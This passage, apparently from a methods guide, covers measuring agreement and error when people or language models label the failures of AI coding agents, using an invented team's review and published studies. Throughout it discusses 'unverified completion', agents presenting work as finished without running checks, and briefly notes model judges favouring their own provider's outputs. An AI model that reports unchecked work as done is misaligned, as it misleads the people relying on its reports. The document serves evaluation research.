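Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to apply MAST's failure modes. Given only the definitions, o1 agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.58. Adding labelled examples to its instructions raised kappa to 0.77 and accuracy from 89% to 94%.

The accuracy is weak evidence that o1 can find failures. The published figures imply that only about 16% of the yes-or-no decisions should have been yes, so a model that never reported a failure would have been about 84% accurate. When given examples, o1 found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct. The test runs came from the small rounds in which the experts had checked their agreement with each other, so there were too few to test o1 on the rarer failure modes.

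That result dates from 2025, and newer models have replaced o1, but researchers still cite the result as a reference. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) uses a model to apply MAST and reports 87.5% agreement on each failed run's main label, citing the earlier 0.77 for context. The two numbers aren't comparable, because 87.5% is raw agreement on a single label and 0.77 is a kappa for many yes-or-no decisions.

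In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), three people divided up a sample of 200 runs and labelled the stage at which each run failed. A model's labels agreed with theirs, with kappas of 0.81 to 1.00. No two people labelled the same runs, so this can't be compared with the agreement between people. The stage of a failure is also probably easier to identify than its cause. A team therefore has to test its own model with its own codebook.

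#### Why a good test score can mislead

In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label about 3,000 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation discussed the progress of software projects. On a test set of 120 emails, the F1 scores for six categories ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. For each category, one researcher then checked 60 emails from the full collection that the model had marked as positive. Depending on the category, between 8% and 54% of these labels were wrong.

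The test set deliberately contained a higher proportion of positive examples than the collection, which can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose a model finds 90% of the true cases of a failure and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. If half of 1,000 test runs have the failure, the model flags 450 runs correctly and 25 incorrectly, so 95% of its positive labels are right. If only 4% of 1,000 ordinary runs have it, the model flags 36 correctly and 48 incorrectly, so most of its positive labels are wrong.

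Something similar happened with the category "mentor engagement", which applied to about 4% of the emails. Of the labels checked, 53% were wrong. Dunivin and colleagues tightened their rules after seeing the errors, which explains some of the mistakes in other categories, but nearly all the wrong labels in this one were also wrong under the original definition. GPT-4o is an old model and a newer one would probably make fewer errors, but the arithmetic applies to any model that makes some.

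Dunivin and colleagues then had GPT-4o reread only its positive labels, with instructions describing the errors they had found. The F1 score for "mentor engagement" rose from 0.55 to 0.79. This second pass adds little work when a label is rare, but it can't recover the cases the model missed the first time.

#### Deciding which labels to automate

The invented team can test a model on the 300 runs its reviewers have labelled, using the weights to restore each agent's true share. The examples in the model's instructions should come from the 120 runs of the first reading, because testing a model on its own examples would make it look better than it is. Each label needs a pass mark set in advance, as it does with human reviewers. *BiasTrace* (2026) tested a model on 100 human-labelled items and dropped two labels from the analysis because kappa was below 0.3. In *The Collaboration Tax*, the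 model's kappa with the experts' majority label ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across four kinds of failure.

The team should also calculate the model's agreement with people separately for each agent. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026) reports that this agreement varied with the category and the pull request's outcome, and recommends automating only the combinations that work well. In the invented review, a model might wrongly accept agent A's polished closing messages as proof of testing but judge agent C's short ones correctly. The error would then look like a real difference between the agents.

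A model also needs the same evidence as a human reviewer. The invented codebook requires an ordinary check on the patch, which a model that only reads text can't do. Fei and colleagues gave their model reviewer the code, logs and data files from each of 800 runs and let it execute programs. For every failure it reported, the model had to cite something a person could look up, such as a line number or an exact value, and another program rejected reports with too little evidence. Some labels don't need a language model. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large software changes, uses fixed rules to detect 18 failure modes. For six others that depend on meaning, it uses a model that isn't told whether the run succeeded.

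Finally, the test of a model reviewer has to cover the result the team will publish. Liang and colleagues used a model to grade proposed repairs, each against several requirements. The model agreed with a person on 91.6% of the individual requirements. But a repair passed only if it met all its requirements, and the model and the person agreed on whether a repair passed in 82.5% of cases.

### Checking an automatic detector

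Fixed rules always give the same answer for the same record, but they can be consistently wrong. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result in about 15% of calls. One detector marked a run as "verified" if the agent sent the calculator the same expression twice. One of the researchers compared the detector's labels with their own for 81 runs. The following table is based on the published totals.

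| | Researcher: agent checked | Researcher: agent did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: verified | 4 | 12 |
| Detector: not verified | 2 | 63 |

Raw agreement was 83%, but kappa was only 0.29 because nearly all the agreement was on runs without a check. Only four of the 16 runs marked "verified" were labeled correctly. The other 12 were mislabeled because the detector counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. The detector also missed two runs with a check, in which the agent said the calculator was wrong but did not repeat the calculation.

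The researcher had chosen which runs to review and could see the automatic labels, so Adeniji and colleagues also recruited two reviewers who saw none of the earlier labels. These reviewers read 40 randomly chosen runs. Their agreement with the detector, measured by kappa, was 0.28 for one and −0.18 for the other, and their agreement with each other was 0.29.

The two figures of 0.29 match by coincidence. The first shows that the detector often differed from one researcher. The second shows that the blind reviewers didn't agree on what counts as verification, so no detector could have agreed well with both. A team in this position has to clarify its definition before improving the detector. "Unverified completion" would be just as hard to label if the codebook didn't specify that a check must run the changed code and show a result.

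#### Sampling what the detector missed

A second detector flagged "quiet replacements", in which an agent used the right value without repeating the calculation or mentioning the calculator's error. It flagged 1,020 events and left 2,148 unflagged. Adeniji and colleagues drew 30 events from each group, shuffled them and hid the flags from the two reviewers.

The first reviewer could decide 23 of the flagged events and confirmed 20, so the detector's *precision*, the share of its flags that were right, was 87%. Estimating *recall*, the share of all real cases that a detector finds, also requires reviewing unflagged events. The reviewer could decide 24 of these and found quiet replacements in ten. Scaled up from the samples to all events, the detector found about 887 quiet replacements and missed about 895, so its recall was 50%. The unscaled counts would give 67% (20 of 30), which is too high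 because the unflagged sample represents more than twice as many events as the flagged one.

Measured against the second reviewer's labels, precision was 75% and recall was 71%. Much of the difference in recall between the two reviewers' labels came from eight events in which the agent had repeated the calculation. The first reviewer had counted these as quiet replacements, although the definition excludes them. Without them, recall against the first reviewer's labels would be 83%.

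#### Testing with planted errors

Another way to test a detector is to insert errors into successful runs and count how many it finds. Mohammadi (2026) did this in *trajectory-judge*, with a simulated customer-support agent and a language model as the detector. When the model was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of four kinds of planted error that had left the reply unchanged. It couldn't have detected any of these errors, because its input was identical to that from the clean runs, which it flagged just as often.

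Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of the original clean runs that were flagged, which gives a score of zero in this case. The model scored 0.69 on these errors when it saw every step but still had to judge only the reply, and a perfect 1.00 when it was instructed to check each step. The clean runs serve the same purpose as decoys in a human review.

### When models replace people

Some teams use language models instead of people to label failures. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) sorts 1,100 failed coding runs into five types. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled each run without seeing the other's answer, and they agreed on 784 runs (71%), with a kappa of 0.60. The researchers calculated agreement after adding evidence to unclear cases and having the models reassess them, so these figures don't measure agreement between the models' first answers.

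Claude Sonnet 5 then settled the 316 disagreements in fresh sessions. It also re-examined 48 runs on which the models had agreed and changed one label. This is weak evidence that the other agreed labels are right, because Sonnet 5 had already chosen them and could repeat its mistakes. One of the five types needs almost no judgement, since it applies whenever the patch changes none of the files in the official repair. Agreement was probably lower for types such as "insufficient validation", which resembles unverified completion.

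Language models can agree with each other much more than human reviewers do. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.60 on 90 items, while the kappa between human reviewers was 0.17. The researchers warn that agreement between models would have made the labels look more than three times as reliable as they were.

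Models may agree because they make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. At that correlation, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.21)). The same correction applies to repeated runs of one task. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only if the analysis ignored these shared errors.

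The risk is greater when the reviewer and the agent come from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that model judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from their own provider, because they accept wrong answers that they would also have given. Models may also have memorized the same official repair, and one of Shen and colleagues' reviewers seems to have memorized one.

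Using models from different companies is sensible but doesn't eliminate shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges from different companies, including some with a different technical design, still tended to be wrong about the same items. Models also disagree sometimes. For *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled agents' failure modes, and their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks. Human experts resolved the disagreements.

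Teams can use disagreement between models to decide which runs people should read. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another on 93% of the texts on which the models mostly agreed, but on only 60% of those on which the models were divided. If two models agreed on 71% of the invented team's 1,700 remaining runs, people would have to read the other 490 or so, which would take roughly 160 hours. They should also read a random 100 of the runs on which the models agreed, which would take another 33 hours, because mistakes shared by both models appear only among those runs.

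## What the figures can support and how to report them

The invented team now has two figures to publish. Unverified completion accounts for a weighted 27.5% of the failed runs, and the reviewers' agreement on that label has a kappa of 0.74. Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so the kappa does not prove that the 27.5% is right, though readers may take it that way.

### What agreement leaves open

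On the 100 overlap runs, one reviewer applied "unverified completion" to 30 runs and the other to 29. But they disagreed about 11 runs, and those disagreements almost cancelled out in the totals. Matching totals are therefore weak evidence that two people apply a label to the same runs.

The developer who settled the disputes also rechecked ten runs on which the reviewers had agreed. Even if all ten labels were right, up to 26% of the agreed labels could be wrong, at 95% confidence. Suppose the developer then rechecks all 100 overlap runs and finds 34 unverified completions. The first reviewer had found 27 of them and had wrongly given the label to three other runs. Both reviewers had missed the same two of the 34, perhaps because they accepted a test that never reached the changed code. Those two runs count as agreements in kappa, just as correct pairs of labels do.

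Coarse categories can also produce high agreement. In the first pilot, merging "unverified completion" with "incomplete change" would have raised agreement from 75% to 88%, about as much as the improved rule raised it in the second pilot. But the team would then have been unable to report how often agents skip their checks.

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) shows the same effect in real data. Two neurologists read the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg and classified each as certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 64 patients (43%), for a kappa of 0.21. Merging "certain" with "probable" and "possible" with "doubtful" raises agreement to 111 patients (74%) and kappa to 0.41. But the merged table no longer shows that one neurologist called 84 patients certain and the other only 44.

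Merging categories can raise or lower kappa. According to *Measurement in Health and Disease*, merging tends to raise kappa when it combines neighbouring grades, which people often confuse, and to lower it when mistakes land in any category regardless of the right answer. A report should give the agreement for the categories used in its results, not for a merged version of them.

### Verbal grades for kappa

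Many papers describe a kappa of 0.74 as "substantial", a term from Landis and Koch's article. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* lists their grades beside Altman's 1991 version. Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a lesson for software engineers, gives a third.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Third Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | No grade | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | Poor | Poor |
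| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Good | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good | Near-perfect |

Landis and Koch named their grades so that they could discuss the neurologists' results in consistent terms. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and gave no evidence that conclusions are safer at 0.61 than at 0.60. The grades still spread, and *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) reports roughly 46,000 citations. It also quotes Krippendorff's stricter convention, which requires an alpha of at least 0.800, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Alpha and kappa are nearly the same for two reviewers, so the invented team's agreement is "substantial" by Landis and Koch's convention but supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's.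 Its 95% interval, from 0.59 to 0.88, covers three of Landis and Koch's grades.

How much agreement is enough depends on the conclusion. The invented team found unverified completion in 20% of agent A's sampled runs and 50% of agent C's. Suppose the reviewers would dispute 11% of each agent's runs. Even if resolving every dispute added the label to A's runs and removed it from C's, the 30-point gap would shrink by at most 22 points, and C would still have the higher share. A five-point gap could disappear or reverse. Reporting this calculation is more useful than calling the agreement "substantial", although it doesn't account for mistakes that both reviewers made.

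### The objection from interpretive research

Some qualitative researchers reject agreement as a measure of quality. In *One size fits all*, the psychologists Braun and Clarke discuss thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning in material such as interviews. "Coding reliability" methods use a fixed codebook and several independent reviewers. Braun and Clarke's own "reflexive" method has no codebook, and the researcher's experience is part of the analysis. In one study they cite, about domestic workers in Hong Kong, a researcher drew on personal experience of hiring such workers. "Codebook" methods lie in between, with a structured list of labels but usually no agreement statistic.

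Braun and Clarke call demonstrating reliability in reflexive analysis "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless". They argue that meaning depends on context and that a researcher's subjectivity helps produce knowledge, so treating that subjectivity as bias misunderstands the method.

McDonald and colleagues think the need to measure agreement depends on the study. They examined papers from two conferences on how people use computers and found that only about one in nine qualitative papers reported an agreement statistic. They consider such statistics unnecessary when labels are a step towards a theory, and potentially harmful when pressure to agree pushes out minority perspectives. But they see a strong argument for measuring agreement when the findings depend on how often something occurs.

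A review of agent failures involves both developing categories and counting how often each occurs. During the first reading, reviewers are still working out the categories, and their differences can suggest better ones. A published share of 27.5% implies that another trained person would assign roughly the same runs to that category, so the team has to test whether that is true. MAST's creators used grounded theory to find their failure modes and measured agreement before they published how common each mode was. *Applying Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement in Grounded Theory Studies in Software Engineering* (Díaz, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) brings agreement statistics into grounded theory itself.

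McDonald and colleagues also suggest that one reviewer is probably enough for a yes-or-no label, but this is doubtful for agent runs. The two blind reviewers who made a yes-or-no judgment about whether agents had checked a calculator's answers reached a kappa of 0.29.

Researchers still disagree about whether interpretive work should meet expectations about agreement and validation. *Performing Rigor* (McDonald and Seberger, 2026) analyses 919 publications that cite the 2019 article and finds that interpretive aims often appear alongside these expectations. It recommends explaining how an interpretation developed instead of relying on "pseudo-quantitative coding practices". *Reporting guidelines for qualitative research* (Braun and Clarke, 2024) objects to universal checklists because their criteria can conflict with the values of interpretive work, and it offers separate guidelines for that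 work. A team that publishes an interpretive essay on why agents skip their checks alongside its percentages needs a kappa only for the percentages.

### How labelling errors change a percentage

Missed cases lower the measured rate of unverified completions, and wrongly applied labels raise it. *Sensitivity* is another name for recall, and *specificity* is the share of runs without the failure to which the reviewer does not apply the label. Against the developer's adjudicated labels, the first reviewer found 27 of 34 cases and correctly withheld the label from 63 of the other 66 runs. Agent C is over-represented in the overlap, so the team weights these runs too. Suppose the weighted sensitivity (Se) is 0.80 and the weighted specificity (Sp) is 0.95.

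As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the observed share *p* combines the true cases that the reviewer finds with the false alarms. If π is the true share, then:

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction in epidemiology:

π = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

If the 27.5% comes from the first reviewer's labels, the corrected share is:

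π = (0.275 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.225/0.75 = 0.30

If 30% of failed runs are unverified completions and the reviewer finds 80% of them, those make up 24% of all failed runs. The reviewer also mislabels 5% of the other failed runs as unverified completions, which adds 3.5 percentage points, so the reviewer reports 27.5%.

If the error rates are the same for every agent, correcting for them leaves A's share at 20% and raises B's from 35% to 40% and C's from 50% to 60%. The labelling errors had therefore reduced the gap between A and C from 40 points to 30.

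The correction can be small even when a reviewer or detector makes many mistakes, because missed cases and false alarms can nearly cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security weaknesses in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. The detector flagged 26.1% of them, and the corrected share was 26.5%. Missed weaknesses (sensitivity 82.5%) had lowered the flagged share by about 4.6 points, while false alarms (specificity 94.2%) had raised it by about 4.3. The error rates were estimated from only 200 skills, and that sample size alone leaves the corrected share uncertain by about five points either way.

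A corrected estimate needs a wider interval because the error rates are estimates too. For the invented team, the interval grows from 22%–33% to roughly 20%–40%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes how to calculate such an interval by simulation. Each repetition resamples the papers under study, draws a new sensitivity and specificity from the range consistent with the validation data, and applies the formula. The interval is the middle 95% of 10,000 results.

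#### When the correction fails

The formula treats the adjudicated labels as correct. If the developer and the reviewers share a misunderstanding, the correction moves the estimate towards the developer's opinion, not the truth.

The validation runs also have to represent the runs in the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the validation set by the same sampling design and applying the same weights. A set of unusually hard runs would make the reviewer look less accurate than they are, and the estimate would be corrected by the wrong amount.

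Another problem is that the correction can produce impossible values for rare labels. If the invented team observed a failure mode in 4% of runs and used the error rates above, the corrected share would be −1%, because a specificity of 0.95 would produce false alarms in 5% of runs even if the mode never occurred. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, warns that at about one case per thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. The study therefore applies the correction only within a preselected group of reports, 78% of which were true cases.

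Low sensitivity can be just as damaging. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested how well a language model found faults in conversations with agents that carry out transactions. In one dataset, the model reported no faults, so the formula had nothing to scale up. The measured sensitivity of about 0.2 also didn't match the reported rate in units, because it was a share of fault patterns and the rate was a share of conversational turns. For the same reason, a team studying coding agents should not use a sensitivity measured per step to correct a percentage of runs.

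#### False differences between agents

When the reviewer's error rates differ between agents, correcting both agents' figures with the average rates can make a false difference larger. Suppose two agents both leave their work unchecked in 30% of failed runs, but the reviewer finds 70% of one agent's cases and 90% of the other's. With a specificity of 0.95 for both, the observed shares are 24.5% and 30.5%, a false gap of six points. Correcting both with the average sensitivity of 0.80 gives 26% and 34%, a gap of eight points.

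*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains why applying the same error rates to different models can make a comparison misleading. The formula that corrects for labeling errors divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a quantity called *J*, so any error from sharing rates between models grows as *J* shrinks. When a language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions, *J* was 0.09 for one and 0.38 for the other. A comparison using shared error rates ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. An alternative called PPI++ bases its estimate on the adjudicated labels and uses the other labels only to adjust that estimate. It was more stable in Fiedler's simulations, but it generally needs adjudicated labels for each model.

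Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a false or at least inflated difference in a study of how models answer questions about things that don't exist. An automatic scorer had an overall F1 score of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the follow-up prompt. By the scorer's labels, the rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 percentage points higher after a prompt expressing certainty than after a neutral one. When another language model labelled the same answers, the difference was only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Neither set of labels came from people, so the second figure isn't necessarily right, but the conclusion depends on which labels are used.

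Using separate error rates for each condition did not solve the problem. In another comparison, using them changed a difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which Crayton considers too wide to use. Crayton calculates that reliably detecting a ten-point difference in false-alarm rates, when those rates are around 20% to 30%, would take 292 negative cases per condition.

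The invented overlap has only 34 unverified completions across all three agents, far too few to estimate sensitivity separately for each. The team should keep the uncorrected shares as its main result, report the corrected figure beside them, and calculate how much the reviewer's error rates would have to differ between agents to overturn the comparison. If specificity is 0.95 for both A and C, their true shares could be equal only if the reviewer found no more than 37% of A's cases and a much higher percentage of C's, up to 100%. Such a large difference seems unlikely, so the conclusion that C skips its checks more often than A is fairly safe.

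### Reporting standards and a checklist

Two published standards cover much of what readers need to judge a review. *Empirical Standards for Software Engineering Research* (2020), from SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the professional association ACM, gives authors and journal reviewers the same short list of criteria for each research method. A paper can omit an "essential" criterion only with a compelling justification, while "desirable" criteria are recommended but do not always apply.

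The ACM SIGSOFT supplement on agreement between raters requires authors to state what people rated, how many people rated it, whether they worked independently, how they resolved disagreements and which statistic measures their agreement. Authors who use only one rater must justify that choice. Desirable additions include the decision rules, examples of disagreements and separate figures for each category. The supplement warns against calculating several coefficients and publishing only the best, and against adopting an interpretive philosophy just to avoid using a second rater.

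It advises authors not to present agreement below an established threshold as good, but it also advises journal reviewers not to reject agreement below it when no evidence supports the threshold and the authors admit the weakness. Because the common thresholds are conventions, a candid account of the disagreements protects authors better than a high agreement rating does.

The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) reproduces 15 items that Kottner, Audigé and colleagues proposed for medical research in 2011. Its items cover how the researchers chose the sample and its size, what information, training and experience the raters had, and whether they were blinded. The checklist also requires a measure of statistical uncertainty, which the SIGSOFT supplement doesn't mention, but it has no item on settling disagreements. *Development of a diagnostic test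 set to assess agreement in breast pathology* suggests also describing the database that supplied the cases and the quality of its data.

Neither list mentions sampling weights or the version of a codebook, so a review of agent runs needs a few more items.

| Item | The invented team's entry |
|---|---|
| Sampling frame | All 2,000 failed runs of agents A, B and C on one benchmark, with versions, dates and reasons for any exclusions |
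| Selection and weights | 100 random runs per agent, with weights of 12, 6 and 2 |
| Codebook | Version 1.1, which the team froze before labelling |
| Reviewers | One labelled all 300 runs; the other took part in the pilots but did not write the codebook |
| Hidden information | Agents' names throughout, and test output until the reviewer had saved a first answer; how often reviewers guessed the agent |
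| Overlap | 100 random runs: 34 from A, 33 from B and 33 from C |
| Agreement before adjudication | Counts, raw agreement and kappa with its interval for every label; for unverified completion, 89% and 0.74 (0.59 to 0.88) |
| Adjudication rule | The reviewers reread and discussed disputed runs; a developer who had labelled none of the 300 decided the rest |
| Results | Weighted shares with intervals, and the effect of labelling errors |
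| Released data | Codebook, both reviewers' original labels, final labels, weights, analysis programs and, where possible, trajectories |

ACM SIGSOFT recommends releasing the material through an archive such as Zenodo, because a personal website or a GitHub page may not preserve it. If a team can't release some trajectories, for instance because they contain a company's private code, it should explain why and release the labels without them.

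### Rewriting a methods paragraph

This invented paragraph resembles many published ones:

Two experienced reviewers used a codebook of common failure modes to label 300 failed runs from three coding agents. Their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.74, and they resolved disagreements through discussion. Unverified completion was a leading cause of failure, accounting for 35% of the runs.

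Every sentence leaves out something that could change a reader's conclusion.

| Sentence | Omission |
|---|---|
| Two experienced reviewers labelled 300 failed runs | How the team selected the runs, and that the second reviewer labelled only 100 |
| They used a codebook | Its version, when the team froze it, and what the reviewers couldn't see |
| Agreement was substantial | The label, coefficient, number of runs and interval, and whether the figure predates discussion |
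| The reviewers resolved disagreements through discussion | That a third person decided some of the runs |
| Unverified completion accounted for 35% of runs | That the figure is unweighted and over-represents agent C |

The rewritten version still has five sentences:

> From 2,000 failed runs on one benchmark, the team drew 100 at random from each of three agents and weighted each run by the number of failed runs it represents (12, 6 or 2, depending on the agent). One reviewer labelled all 300 using version 1.1 of the codebook, which the team had frozen beforehand. This reviewer never saw the agents' names and saw the test output only after giving a first answer. A second reviewer, who had practised in the pilots, independently labelled a random 100 of the runs. Before any discussion, the two agreed about unverified completion on 89 of those 100 (Cohen's kappa 0.74, 95% interval 0.59 to 0.88).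 They then discussed their disagreements, and a developer who had labelled none of the runs settled the rest. By the first reviewer's labels, unverified completion accounts for a weighted 27.5% of failed runs (95% interval 22% to 33%, sampling error only). Correcting for labelling errors raises the estimate to about 30% (20% to 40%). The codebook, all original labels and the agreement figures for every category are in a public archive.
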